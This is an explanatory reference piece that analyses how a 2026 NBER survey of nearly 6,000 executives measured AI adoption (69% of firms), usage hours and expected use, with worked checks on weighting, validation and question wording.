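# How many firms use AI, and how much: the adoption and usage figures in the February 2026 NBER executive survey

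## How the survey was carried out

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Four research teams collected the answers between November 2025 and January 2026, and the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US non-profit that circulates economists' working papers, published the results in February 2026. Across the four countries, 69% of firms used some form of artificial intelligence (AI), 75% expected to use it within three years, and the executives used it for about 1.5 hours a week.

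Earlier estimates of how many firms use AI differ by more than a factor of ten. The researchers who ran this survey suspected that much of the spread came from differences in respondents, question wording and timing. So they put the same questions to senior people in all four countries within the same three months, and took care to verify that those people were who they claimed to be.

### The four panels

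Each team added AI questions to an existing survey panel, a group of firms that have agreed to answer a short online questionnaire at regular intervals.

| Panel | Run by | AI questions asked | Responses | Respondents in senior posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU) | Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta | November 2025 | about 1,000 a month | about 70% |
| UK Decision Maker Panel (DMP) | Bank of England | November 2025 to January 2026 | about 2,500 a month | over 90% |
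| Bundesbank Online Panel – Firms | Deutsche Bundesbank, Germany's central bank | January 2026 | about 2,500 to the AI questions | over 90% |
| Business Outlook Scenarios Survey | Macquarie University, Australia | 1 to 8 December 2025 | 602 firms | 87% |

The US and UK response counts are for a typical month of the whole panel, so adding them to the German and Australian counts does not give an exact total. Germany and Australia supplied about 3,100 of the nearly 6,000 responses, which leaves roughly 2,800 for the United States and the United Kingdom together.

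The SBU began in 2014. It regularly asks executives for their firm's past and current sales and employment, then asks them to give several possible outcomes for next year's figures and the probability of each. Executives who answer these questions every month should find a question about AI use easy. The DMP, which the Bank of England launched in 2016, asks about sales, prices, wages, employment and investment.

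The German panel started in 2020. The Bundesbank splits its firms at random into three groups and surveys one group each month, so every firm answers once a quarter. Because only one group was surveyed in January, the panel produced about 2,500 responses that month, compared with 8,000 to 9,000 in a full quarter. Macquarie's panel, founded in 2024, is the youngest and by far the smallest.

The panels also set different minimum firm sizes. The DMP covers UK firms with ten or more employees, and the median firm in the population it samples has about 100. The Bundesbank accepts almost any registered business with at least one employee or more than €12,500 in annual turnover. Very small firms get very little weight in the German results, which reduces the effect of this difference.

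Only the Bank of England had asked about AI before, between February and April 2025, so the data can show growth in AI use up to the winter of 2025–26 only for British firms.

### How the teams found executives and checked them

In the United States, Atlanta Fed staff identify likely candidates from public and commercial sources, then phone them to confirm their job and company before moving them to the online panel. In the United Kingdom, a team at the University of Nottingham phones a random sample of firms to recruit participants. The Bundesbank draws its sample from Germany's official business register. The central bank's name helps with recruitment in all three countries, since a finance director who would ignore a market research firm may well take a call made on behalf of the Bank of England.

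SBU and DMP respondents are unpaid, which Yotzov and colleagues count as an advantage because payment attracts impostors. Chandler and Paolacci (2017) found in *Lie for a Dime* that impostors can make up as much as 80% of the participants in a paid online study aimed at a narrow group. Suppose that 1 in 100 people on a paid survey site is a senior executive, and another 4 falsely claim to be one to collect the fee. Four out of five "executives" in the sample would then be fake, even though nearly everyone on the site is honest. The problem is worse for rare target groups such as chief executives.

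Executives are not paid to take part. The paper lists other incentives: a chance to share their views, a continuing relationship with the central bank, early access to the results and perhaps a sense of civic duty.

In the first version of the paper, Yotzov and colleagues wrote that they either do not pay respondents or, "in the case of Australian data", rely on data checks against falsified answers. This probably means that Australian respondents received some payment. Australia accounts for 602 firms, about a tenth of the total, so even a fair number of impostors there would not change the four-country average much, but the Australian figures on their own deserve more caution than the others.

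Participation is voluntary, which may also bias the samples. Executives who keep answering a central bank's questionnaire for years may run better-organised firms than those who decline, and better-organised firms may adopt new software sooner. The SBU sample closely matches the US economy by industry and region, and the DMP sample matches the British economy by industry, but both could still over-represent well-run firms.

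Respondents' roles are clearest for the British panel, where about 14% are chief executives, 64% are finance directors, 15% hold other senior management posts and 7% do something else. These figures are averages over 2017 to 2025, so the mix of people who answered the AI questions may differ slightly. In the United States, only about 70% of respondents hold a senior post of any kind.

The British respondents are largely finance directors. They see the budgets and invoices, so they should know whether their firm pays for AI. They are probably less likely to know that a salesperson drafts emails with a free chatbot. If such unnoticed use is common, the survey undercounts it.

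### What a share of firms means

Most of the survey's percentages are employment-weighted shares, which are easy to misread. In an invented economy with 1,000 employees, one firm employs 600 people and four others employ 100 each. The big firm and one of the small ones use AI.

Suppose five firms employ 1,000 people in total, and the two that use AI employ 700 of them. A firm-weighted share counts every firm once, so the share using AI is 40%. An employment-weighted share counts each firm in proportion to its number of employees, so the share is 70%, the percentage of people who work at a firm that uses AI. The employment-weighted share is higher whenever large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI.

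Neither number measures how much AI anyone uses. Suppose the big firm's only AI user is a marketing assistant who writes one advertisement a week with a chatbot, while all 100 employees at the small firm work with AI all day. Both firms count in full as users, so the employment-weighted share is still 70%, even though only 101 of the 1,000 employees, about 10%, use AI.

In this reference, a firm counts as having adopted AI if it reports currently using at least one AI technology, however little. Usage intensity means how much AI is used. Yotzov and colleagues acknowledge that their adoption figures capture only whether a firm uses AI at all, which economists call the extensive margin, and not how intensively it does so. The executive survey's closest measure of intensity is the number of hours a week that respondents themselves use AI, and a finance director's hours may be a poor guide to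 those of the firm's programmers or warehouse staff.

The researchers weighted the US, UK and German results by employment but left the Australian results unweighted, so each Australian firm counts equally. They then averaged the four countries in proportion to the number of responses. Germany therefore has the largest weight, about 42%, while the United States has at most a sixth, although more people work there than in the other three countries combined. "69% of firms" is a loose description of the resulting figure, which averages three employment-weighted shares and one firm-weighted share.

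This is a defensible way to summarise four surveys because it gives larger samples more weight, but it does not produce an estimate for the four economies combined. For most purposes, the separate country figures are better.

### The validation checks

Before they turned to AI, the authors ran two checks on the quality of the panels. Both cover only the US and UK panels.

In the first check, the authors compare ten years of survey answers with national statistics. They plot the sales growth executives reported against GDP growth, and reported employment growth against national payroll figures. The lines move together, and they find the fit about equally good before the pandemic, during the COVID recession and after it. They conclude that the surveys are "accurate and representative of macro aggregates".

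A note under the chart weakens that conclusion. The authors adjusted the survey series to match the average and variance of the official series over the period shown, so the two lines must sit at the same height and swing by about the same amount, whatever the executives said. The chart still shows that reported growth rose and fell when national growth did, but this would also be true of a panel whose firms consistently grew twice as fast as the average firm.

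The second check compares forecasts with outcomes. Once a quarter, executives predict their firm's sales and employment growth over the next twelve months. The researchers group the forecasts by size, plot the average actual growth for each group and fit a line. The slopes are 0.49 for sales (roughly 36,000 observations) and 0.47 for employment (roughly 41,000), apparently for the British panel.

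A slope of 1 would mean that differences in forecast sales growth were fully matched by differences in actual growth, and a slope of 0 would mean that the forecasts had no predictive value. The slope was 0.49, so if one group of executives expected sales to grow ten percentage points faster than another group did, their sales grew about five points faster on average. Yotzov and colleagues describe the forecasts as accurate and write that predictions line up "tightly" with what followed. The executives clearly know something about their firms' futures, and with this many observations the slope is almost certainly not due to chance. But the actual differences were, on average, only about half as large as predicted. The chart also plots group averages, which hide how far individual firms landed from the line, so it looks tidier than a chart of individual firms would.

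The researchers also matched British firms' answers on sales and employment to the annual accounts in a commercial database of UK companies, and found a very strong relationship. This comparison, reported in the appendix, may be more relevant because it tests whether respondents correctly report present facts about their own firm, and current AI use is the same kind of fact.

All three comparisons concern sales and staffing, so none tests the answers about AI. A finance director can look up turnover and headcount in the firm's books. The books don't record whether the firm "uses AI", so that answer depends on what the respondent knows about colleagues' habits and what he or she counts as AI. Two equally careful finance directors could give opposite answers about identical firms, and both would pass every check above. A direct test would compare the answers with software invoices or usage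 logs.

Neither of the two main checks covered the German and Australian panels, which supplied about half of the responses. The Bundesbank's panel has a large sample and draws on an official register, so there is no particular reason to distrust it, but the authors do not compare its results with outside data.

### Versions of the paper

The paper has gone through three versions, and people who quote it do not always make clear which one they have read.

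Yotzov and colleagues released the first paper in February 2026, as NBER Working Paper 34836 and through the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. In the abstract, they described the results as "the first representative international data on firm-level AI use" and reported that around 70% of firms used AI and over 80% saw no effect on jobs or productivity.

In March 2026 Yotzov and colleagues revised the text and reworded the abstract. The new abstract, which also appears on the NBER's web page, drops the claim to be first, gives adoption as 69% and changes "over 80%" to "nine in ten". The data did not change, and the main text of both versions has the same adoption rates, weekly hours and shares of firms that saw no effect (more than 90% for employment and 89% for productivity). The Atlanta Fed issued the paper in its own series on 24 March, as Working Paper 2026-3,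 with the original abstract. "Over 80%" and "nine in ten" therefore both appear in print, but they describe the same set of survey answers. The NBER's short summary for general readers, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, also draws on that set.

The October 2026 revision contains new data. The researchers had planned to repeat the AI questions twice a year, and in the summer of 2026 they surveyed nearly 9,000 executives, adding Canada, Mexico and South Africa to the original four countries. In that survey, adoption was 78%, and executives' own use averaged 2.1 hours a week. Because the new averages include three more countries, the difference between the old and new figures reflects both growth in AI use and a change in who answered.

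The figures in this reference come from the first wave of the survey, with answers from November 2025 to January 2026, unless they are labeled as summer 2026 figures.

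## The 69% of firms that reported using AI

The adoption figure comes from one question, which executives in all four countries answered: "Which of the following artificial intelligence technologies, if any, does your business currently use?" They could pick as many items as they liked from a list:

- data processing using machine learning, meaning software that learns patterns from examples (a bank's system for spotting fraudulent card payments, say)
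- visual content creation
- text generation using large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT
- image processing using machine learning, such as a camera system that picks out faulty parts on a production line
- robotics
- autonomous vehicles
- other

Yotzov and colleagues count a firm as using AI if its executive ticked any AI option. There is no minimum number of users, hours or pounds spent, so an estate agency where one person has a ChatGPT subscription counts as much as an equally large insurance broker that has rebuilt its whole operation around AI. The question also has no time window, so respondents must decide for themselves whether a trial that ended last month is "current". It covers both the software a firm pays for and, if the executive knows about them, free tools that staff have found for themselves.

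The list covers much more than chatbots. A bank that has screened payments with machine learning for ten years counts as an adopter even if it blocks ChatGPT. A car plant whose welding robots repeat a fixed sequence of movements might count too, if its finance director takes "robotics" to mean any robot. So the 69% is not the share of firms using generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The most common answer was text generation, which 41% of firms reported using.

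A list also helps executives remember what their firms use. An executive who would answer "no" to "Do you use AI?" may see "image processing" and remember the cameras in the packing hall. That probably makes the answers more complete, but it also adds uses that the executive would not otherwise have thought of as AI.

In the British data that Yotzov and colleagues use to study which firms adopt AI, the average firm uses 1.4 of the technologies, counting the firms that use none, and about 64% of firms use at least one. Adopters therefore use about 2.2 technologies on average (1.4 divided by 0.64), so many of them ticked more than one box. But a firm that ticked two boxes may not use much more AI than a firm that ticked one, because a single ChatGPT subscription can produce both text and pictures.

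### How four national rates become 69%

Adoption was 78% in the United States, 71% in the United Kingdom, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. The first three rates are employment-weighted and the Australian one is not. The 69% is the average of all four, weighted by number of responses.

Readers can recalculate that average from the approximate sample sizes in Yotzov and colleagues' June 2026 conference slides. The table also includes two other sets of weights for comparison.

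| Country | Adoption | Responses (approx.) | Weight by responses | Equal weight | People in work (approx.) | Weight by workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | 1,100 | 17% | 25% | 164 million | 63% |
| United Kingdom | 71% | 2,000 | 31% | 25% | 34 million | 13% |
| Germany | 65% | 2,700 | 42% | 25% | 46 million | 18% |
| Australia | 59% | 600 | 9% | 25% | 15 million | 6% |
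| **Average adoption** | | | **68.5%** | **68.3%** | | **73.7%** |

Multiplying each country's responses by its adoption rate gives 858 for the United States, 1,420 for the United Kingdom, 1,755 for Germany and 354 for Australia. These add up to 4,387, which is 68.5% of the 6,400 responses, or 69% after rounding.

All the sample sizes except Australia's, 602, are rounded, and they add up to more than the "nearly 6,000" responses in the paper, so one or two of them are probably too high. With 1,000 American, 1,800 British and 2,500 German responses, which fit the paper's total better, the average is 68.4%. That rounds to 68%, not 69%, but the national rates are also rounded to the nearest point, which is enough to explain the difference.

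Weighting the countries equally hardly changes the result, because the two countries with the most responses, Germany and the United Kingdom, have rates in the middle of the range. The high American rate and the low Australian rate roughly offset each other under both weightings.

Weighting by workforce raises the American weight from 17% to 63% and the average to about 74%. The employment totals in the table are rounded national figures for late 2025, and they include public employees and self-employed people, whom the panels mostly do not cover. The exact totals make little difference, since the average would still fall between 72.7% and 74.5% if the American share of the workforce were anywhere between 55% and 70%. The four totals also agree with a calculation in the paper that equates a 0.7% fall in employment with 1.75 million jobs, which implies about 250 million jobs in all.

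Because the average is weighted by responses, it depends partly on how many firms answer in each country. If the Bundesbank had put the AI questions to all three of its groups of firms instead of one and received 8,000 answers, the four-country average would have been 67%, even with German adoption still at 65% and no firm behaving differently.

### What the percentage describes

The 69% most nearly means that roughly seven in ten employees across the four panels work for a firm whose executive reported some use of AI. This is slightly imprecise because the Australian figure is unweighted. The figures for the other three countries are all shares of employment, and they average 69.5%.

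People who quote the survey, including the researchers, usually say "firms" instead. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, a follow-up by the team behind the US panel, write that 78 percent of US firms are using AI. TechInformed, a trade publication, describes the same figure as the share of the labour force working at firms that have adopted AI. The second wording is much closer to what the researchers calculated, although "labour force" also includes government workers and the unemployed, whom a survey of firms doesn't cover.

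The difference matters because most businesses are small. Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More than Just Plug &amp; Play*, break down British adoption by size of firm, using a regular business survey by the Office for National Statistics:

| Employees | Firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 0–9 | 24.3% |
| 10–49 | 27.2% |
| 50–99 | 35.6% |
| 100–249 | 38.2% |
| 250 or more | 44.4% |

If every firm in that survey counted equally, the overall rate would be close to the 24% at the top of the table, because the great majority of British businesses have fewer than ten employees. Weighting by employment would give a much higher rate, because firms with 250 or more employees employ a large part of the workforce. All of these rates, including the one for the largest firms, are far below the 71% in the Bank of England's panel, so weighting cannot be the only reason the two surveys disagree.

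Yotzov and colleagues do not publish the executive survey's adoption rate with every firm counted once, but the British data allow a rough estimate of how much lower it would be. The 64% rate mentioned above (63.6% before rounding) covers 2,793 firms, and the researchers appear to have counted each one once. Some of those firms last answered in spring 2025, when the employment-weighted rate was 61%, and the rest answered the following winter, when it was 71%. If about 2,000 firms last answered in winter, the employment-weighted rate for the same mix would be about 68%. Counting every firm once therefore seems to lower British adoption by four or five points.

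That is a modest drop, but it applies only to the firms in the panel, which were all drawn from businesses with at least ten employees. A figure for all British businesses would also have to cover smaller ones, and their adoption rate can't be worked out from this survey.

The 78% is the share of US firms that reported using AI, not the share of workers, and a firm counts in full however few of its staff use it. In a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) puts the share of individuals who used generative AI for work at about 41% in November 2025, the month the US executives answered the survey.

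Anyone quoting "78%" now needs to give a date as well, because two different figures happen to have that value. One is the American rate for November 2025. The other is the seven-country average for summer 2026, which Orrell (2026) reported in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, a newsletter on AI and work, as the share of surveyed firms that use AI.

### How far to trust the country ranking

In its summary for general readers, the NBER reports that the United States has the highest rate and Australia the lowest. The evidence is much stronger for the American lead than for Australia's last place.

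The surveys ran in different months, which complicates comparisons between countries. British adoption rose by ten points between February–April 2025 and November 2025–January 2026, a little over one point a month. If other countries moved at a similar pace, a two-month gap between surveys would account for about two points. The Atlanta Fed asked its question in November and the Bundesbank asked in January, so German firms had two extra months to start using AI, but their adoption rate was still 13 points lower than that of US firms. The difference would probably have been slightly larger if both banks had asked in the same month.

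The German panel also includes very small firms and the British panel does not, but this probably explains only a small part of the six-point gap between the two countries. If firms with fewer than ten employees accounted for a tenth of the employment in the German results, and their adoption rate were 15 points below that of other German firms, leaving them out would raise the German figure by only 1.5 points, to 66.5%. Adjusting for the later German survey date would lower the figure by about a point.

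The weights are a more serious problem for Australia, the only country with an unweighted figure. If employment weights raised the Australian rate by as much as they appear to raise the British one, it would rise from 59% to about 64%. Australian executives also answered in the first week of December, around a month before the Germans, and adjusting for that might add another point. Together the two adjustments would put Australia level with Germany at 65%. This calculation is rough because it applies British numbers to Australian firms, but it shows that the six-point difference between the two countries could come entirely from weighting and survey timing.

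The rates are also subject to sampling error. If every firm counted equally, the margin of error at the 95% level would be about four points either way for Australia, which had about 600 firms, two and a half for the United States, and two for the United Kingdom and Germany. The real margins are larger because the results are weighted by employment, so a change in one very big retailer's answer can affect the rate more than the answers of a hundred small builders.

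The American lead over Germany would hold even if the real margins of error were twice as large. The seven-point gap between the United States and the United Kingdom and the six-point gap between the United Kingdom and Germany are less certain, but in both cases the reported order is still more likely than the reverse.

None of this accounts for differences in who answered. About 30% of the US respondents hold no senior post, compared with fewer than 10% in Britain and Germany. A middle manager might know more than a senior executive about what colleagues do all day, or less about what other departments have bought, and it is hard to guess which effect is stronger. Yotzov and colleagues warn in their conference slides that estimates depend on the question, the date, the choice of firms and "who in the firm you ask".

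### Can an executive know whether the firm uses AI?

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed senior executives because, they argue, knowledge about AI's effects is scattered across the economy, and no forecaster or technology company has enough of it to judge every industry. Executives have strong reasons to stay informed about their own firms and, the researchers write, "the best line of sight" on how AI will affect those firms in the next few years. Few other data sources record executives' views.

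This argument is strong for questions about plans and budgets, which executives decide, and somewhat weaker for the adoption question. An executive can see across departments, which is an advantage over a junior employee who fills in a government form and knows only one office. But whether anyone in a large firm uses AI depends on the habits of hundreds of people, and executives don't decide most of those.

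Yotzov and colleagues describe executives' answers about their personal use of AI as less prone to measurement error, because respondents are reporting on themselves and not on the whole business. This implies that the answers about the whole business are more prone to it.

The survey offers slight evidence that some executives underreport their firm's AI use. About 72% of respondents said they personally use AI in a typical working week, while 69% said their business uses it. Both figures use the same weights, so at least 3% of respondents, after weighting, seem to use AI themselves yet report that their firm uses none. Rounding or skipped questions could explain part of this gap. But the true share could also be much higher, because some executives at AI-using firms don't use AI themselves, and their share must be added to the three-point gap to get the share of respondents whose answers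 conflict.

Those executives may have answered carefully. A finance director who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email, for example, could reasonably consider this a personal habit rather than the business using AI.

A simple calculation suggests that many executives apply some threshold of this kind. If the 41% of individuals who use generative AI for work, by Allen's figure, were spread evenly across firms, the chance that nobody used it at a firm with ten employees would be 0.59 to the tenth power, or about half a percent. At a firm with 100 employees, it would be practically zero. Users are not spread evenly, since a roofing company may have none while everyone at a software company may use AI. Even so, if executives counted every use by every employee, the American rate should be well above 78%, particularly since the biggest firms get the most weight. The executives who answered "none"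 either didn't know what their staff were doing or didn't think it counted.

Other executives may make the opposite error and count uses that barely exist. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* covers businesses in the bank's district, which includes Arkansas and parts of six neighbouring states. Some 34% of those surveyed said a small share of their employees used AI tools regularly, and 25% said they were testing such tools. The executive survey has no separate option for firms that are only testing AI, so one executive could reasonably count a trial with five people as "currently using" AI, while another could reasonably leave it out.

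Some executives may also have reported using AI to make a good impression. An executive who has spent a year telling the board about the firm's AI strategy is unlikely to report that the firm uses none. According to TechInformed's account of Allen's note, this tendency, known as social desirability, is one possible reason why surveys of AI adoption disagree. Others include how substantial a use has to be before respondents report it and how much the person answering knows.

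Unnoticed AI use lowers the 69% figure, while trials and wishful answers raise it. There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out, and the survey provides no way to measure either. The figure does show fairly well whether a senior person thinks of the firm as one that uses AI, which is useful to know because the same judgement probably shapes next year's budget.

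## What firms used AI for, and what they expected to use

Text generation with LLMs was the most common use of AI in the executive survey, at 41% of firms across the four countries. The table also shows the share of adopters that used each technology, calculated by dividing the share of all firms that used it by the 69% that used any AI.

| Technology | All firms | Adopters | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
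| Text generation using LLMs | 41% | 59% | A letting agency drafts descriptions of its flats with a chatbot |
| Visual content creation | about 30% | about 43% | A bakery makes pictures for its online adverts |
| Data processing using machine learning | about 30% | about 43% | A supermarket predicts from past sales how many sandwiches each branch will need |
| Image processing using machine learning | 20% | 29% | A dentist's software marks possible cavities on an X-ray |
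| Robotics | 9% | 13% | A warehouse machine recognises parcels of different shapes and picks them up |
| Autonomous vehicles | 3% | 4% | A driverless truck carries ore around a mine |

The shares in the "all firms" column add up to about 133%. Dividing that by the 69% of firms that use AI gives an average of 1.9 technologies per adopter, not counting "other".

Like the 69%, these shares are mostly weighted by employment, so the 9% for robotics means that roughly 9% of employees work for a firm with some AI-driven robots. The share of firms with such robots is probably much smaller.

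The 41% for text generation is lower than one might expect. It implies that 28% of firms, or four in ten adopters, used AI but reported no text generation. Some of them must be long-standing users of machine learning. Others may use chatbots often but have reported that use under another category. For example, if an accounts clerk pastes a spreadsheet into a chatbot and asks which customers pay late, the finance director could reasonably call that data processing.

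Technopolis, a consultancy, surveyed 3,500 British businesses for the UK government between February and May 2025 and found a much higher share, with 85% of adopters using "natural language processing and text generation tools". That category is wider because it also includes software that reads text, such as a program that sorts incoming emails by subject. This difference in definitions probably explains much of the gap between 59% and 85%.

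The ranking of AI uses is better established than the percentages. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks a much larger and more varied set of businesses about a similar list. Its June 2026 results show the same order as the executive survey, but at far lower levels: 18% of firms used LLMs, 16% visual content creation, 12% data processing and 6% image processing (The Next Web, 2026).

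The same three uses led the ONS results in late 2023. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at the University of Cambridge, suggests that a firm using AI in these ways could, for example, spend less on outside advertising or replace an outsourced customer-service team with a chatbot.

### What the list leaves out

The list sorts AI by type of technology, so it doesn't show which departments use AI or for which tasks. For example, a hotel that uses a chatbot to write its weekly menu and an energy supplier that uses one to answer most of its customer complaints would both tick "text generation". A question about business functions would put the hotel's use under marketing and the energy supplier's under customer service, which would give a much better idea of whose work had changed. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses US Census data that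 separate business functions from workers' tasks.

The list also has no entry for writing software, which is a serious gap. A software company whose programmers generate most of their code with AI would presumably tick "text generation", because code is text, or "other", and either way its answer would look the same as the hotel's.

AI agents, which are systems that carry out jobs of several steps with little supervision, are also missing. An agent might read an invoice, match it to an order, query a wrong amount with the supplier and schedule the payment. An executive whose firm had such an agent could tick "data processing", "text generation" or both, but so could an executive whose staff did each step by hand and occasionally asked a chatbot for help.

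When the survey began in November 2025, this may not have mattered much for most firms. Technopolis found that agents were the least used technology among British adopters in spring 2025. Their use has since grown, at least in big companies. *The state of AI in 2026*, the annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. About two in ten of all respondents were scaling up agents that write software, and nearly a third said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own.

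McKinsey's respondents may well be keener on AI than the average firm, so those levels call for some caution. The rise among large organisations is still informative. The executive survey's list could not have shown it, because a large firm that moved from chatbots to agents during 2026 would have ticked the same boxes before and after.

### The 75% that expected to use AI

The survey asked executives which technologies their business currently used, and then asked about the same list, "And which do you intend to make use of over the next three years?" Across the four countries, 75% picked at least one technology they intended to use, compared with 69% for current use.

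Data processing using machine learning was the most common expected use, ahead of text generation. Among current uses, it was level with visual content creation. Yotzov and colleagues take this to mean that firms expect to build up their capacity to process data with AI, even though they do not yet use it as widely.

That reading is plausible. A firm can buy a chatbot subscription and start generating text in ten minutes. Predicting which customers are about to leave takes longer because somebody has to collect years of sales records, clean them and connect them to the software. Firms are therefore more likely to include a prediction project in a three-year plan than a chatbot subscription.

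But the answers would look similar if many executives had read the question differently. "Which do you intend to make use of?" can mean either "which will you be using?" or "which will you take up next?" An executive who read it the second way, and whose firm already used AI to generate text, would leave that box empty and tick data processing. Text generation would then fall in the ranking because so many firms already had it. A third possibility is that data processing appeals to finance directors, who make up most of the British respondents and spend much of their week working with data.

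The British results by industry suggest that the second reading was fairly common. In 11 of 14 industries, the expected share was higher than the current one. In the other three it was lower:

| UK industry | Currently used AI | Intended to use AI over the next three years |
|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 86% | 80% |
| Information and communications | 83% | 79% |
| Professional and scientific services | 87% | 84% |

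These are the three industries with the highest current use. Taken literally, the figures mean that banks, software companies and law firms planned to give up AI faster than their competitors planned to adopt it. A few firms may have expected to drop trials, but it is much harder to believe that firms employing 6% of the finance industry's workers meant to stop using every kind of AI on the list, including machine learning and language models.

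The same panel was asked both questions in the same months, so sampling error is a weaker explanation than it would be for two separate surveys. It is still possible, because one big bank skipping the second question could shift the finance figure by several points. But the drop appears in exactly the industries where most firms had nothing left to adopt for the first time, and a misreading would show most clearly there.

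If this happened elsewhere, the 75% is too low. The expected share equals the current share, plus non-users who intend to start, minus current users who ticked nothing. Suppose that 6% of all firms were current users who ticked nothing. Then 12% of firms, rather than 6%, were non-users who intended to start, and 81% of firms would actually be using AI. The 6% is borrowed from British finance and is only an illustration, but with a figure that size, the wording could have halved the expected growth.

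Executives were asked what they intended, but people who quote the survey tend to report the answers as expectations. Yotzov and colleagues write that 75% of executives "expect" their firms to use AI, and the NBER summary uses the same word.

### How fast adoption had been growing

A rise of six points in three years would be very slow by recent standards. In the British panel, adoption rose from 61% in February–April 2025 to 71% in November 2025–January 2026, and use of every listed technology increased.

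The midpoints of the two rounds are nine months apart, so British adoption grew by about 1.1 points a month. The six-point rise expected across the four countries works out at about 0.17 points a month, between six and seven times slower.

Adoption can't keep rising by 1.1 points a month, since it would pass 100% in a little over two years. A fairer projection is based on how quickly non-users take up AI. In Britain, the share of firms not using AI fell from 39% to 29% in nine months, which means about a quarter of non-users started. If a quarter of the remaining non-users started every nine months, the four-country share without AI would fall from 31% to a little under 10% in three years, and adoption would reach about 90%. Adoption would reach only 75% if just one in five of the current non-users started over those three years.

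British executives also expected AI use to stay well below 90%. A simple average of the 14 industries gives 71% for current use, which happens to match the published British rate, and 79% for intended use. So they probably expected a rise of about eight points in three years, just after a rise of ten points in nine months.

Part of the measured growth might reflect a change in what executives call AI. An executive who didn't count a colleague's use of a chatbot in March 2025 might have counted it by December, after months of news about AI. The ONS results suggest that most of the growth was real, or at least that other surveys found it too. According to the law firm CMS, they show the share of UK businesses with ten or more employees that use AI rising from 12% in late 2023 to 35% in mid-2026, or roughly 0.8 points a month. The ONS survey had different respondents and a much lower starting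 level. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), likewise describes adoption by American firms as growing rapidly, although most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

### The 78% in summer 2026

In the summer 2026 wave, 78% of firms used AI, already above the 75% that executives had predicted about half a year earlier for the next three years.

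But the summer average also includes Canada, Mexico and South Africa. If adoption is unusually high in those countries, adding them could have raised the average without any growth in the original four.

We can estimate how high it would have to be by assuming that the new countries supplied a third of the respondents, since the total rose from nearly 6,000 to nearly 9,000, and that the researchers again weighted each country by its number of responses.

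| Average adoption in Canada, Mexico and South Africa | Implied average in the original four countries |
|---|---|
| 60% | 87% |
| 70% | 82% |
| 78% | 78% |
| 84% | 75% |
| 96% | 69% |

Adoption in the original four countries could have stayed at 69% only if nearly every firm in the new countries used AI. That is hard to believe, so adoption in the original four almost certainly grew. It could have remained below 75% only if the new countries averaged above 84%, which is higher than the US rate of the previous November. The 84% threshold assumes that the new countries supplied a third of the responses, but it doesn't depend much on that share. It would be about 83% if they supplied 40% of the responses and 87% if they supplied a quarter.

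An average of 84% is unlikely but possible. British finance and professional firms were already above it in the winter, and a new panel with many large or technology-minded firms could reach it. The limited outside evidence for Canada suggests a lower figure. *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* (Friesen, 2026) reports a Statistics Canada survey in which 52.7% of businesses had no plans to use AI. In Britain too, official surveys produce much lower rates than executive panels, so that figure is a poor guide to what a panel of Canadian executives would report. Still, it gives no reason to think that Canada is far ahead of the United States.

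British growth in 2025 provides a separate check. At that rate, 1.1 percentage points a month, adoption across all four countries would have risen from 69% to about 77% in seven months. If instead the same share of non-users had started using AI each month as in Britain, adoption would have reached about 75%. Both estimates are close to the 78% in the summer wave, though neither includes the new countries.

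The original four countries had probably reached or passed 75% by the summer of 2026, about two and a half years earlier than expected. Checking this would require the summer average for those four countries alone, calculated with the winter weights.

### Why executives expected so little growth

The wording of the question probably explains part of the shortfall, because some current users seem to have ticked nothing. It may also have affected non-users' answers, because it asked about intentions, which are decisions already made. An executive who had never discussed AI with the board, but thought the firm would probably end up using it, could truthfully tick nothing. The same executive would have answered differently if asked, "How likely is it that your business will use AI in three years?" Members of the American panel could have answered that question, since they are regularly asked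 for similar probabilities about sales and employment.

Other surveys have also found that few firms plan to start using AI. In the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, carried out by Technopolis, 16% of businesses used AI, another 5% planned to, and 80% neither used it nor planned to, so about one non-user in 17 had a plan. Friesen reports that the share of Canadian businesses planning to use AI has more than doubled since 2024. A forecast based on Canadian firms' 2024 plans would therefore have missed all the firms that made plans later.

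The time horizon also seems to matter. In the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) for December 2025, 18% of businesses used AI and 21% expected to within six months, a rise of half a point a month. This is three times the pace implied by the executive survey, although BTOS adoption started from a much lower level. Firms can probably describe the next six months fairly well because the purchases are already in the budget. Few have definite plans for software they might buy in 2028, so their stated intentions barely reflect the later years.

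A lot of adoption also happens without a plan. A software supplier may add an AI assistant to a firm's accounting package, or sales staff may start using a free chatbot without their director's knowledge. CMS reports that 55% of employees use AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses report using it. The 55% includes people who use AI only for their studies, but some of the others surely work for businesses whose executives do not intend to adopt AI.

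Executives might still be right about some of the remaining firms. Those that had not taken up AI by the winter of 2025–26 included many hotels, restaurants and builders, and a roofing company may sensibly decide to wait. Growth would then slow as adoption got closer to the firms with the least use for AI. The expected rates partly reflect this. Only 68% of British accommodation and food firms intended to use AI over the next three years, the lowest share of any industry, though that was still ten points above their current rate.

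Firms expected little growth in AI adoption but a much wider effect on productivity. Only 11% reported that AI had affected their productivity over the past three years, while 40% expected it to do so over the next three. New adopters could account for only six points of that 29-point increase, so most of it has to come from firms that already used AI and expected to get more out of it. A yes-or-no measure of adoption cannot show that change.

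## Which firms were more likely to use AI

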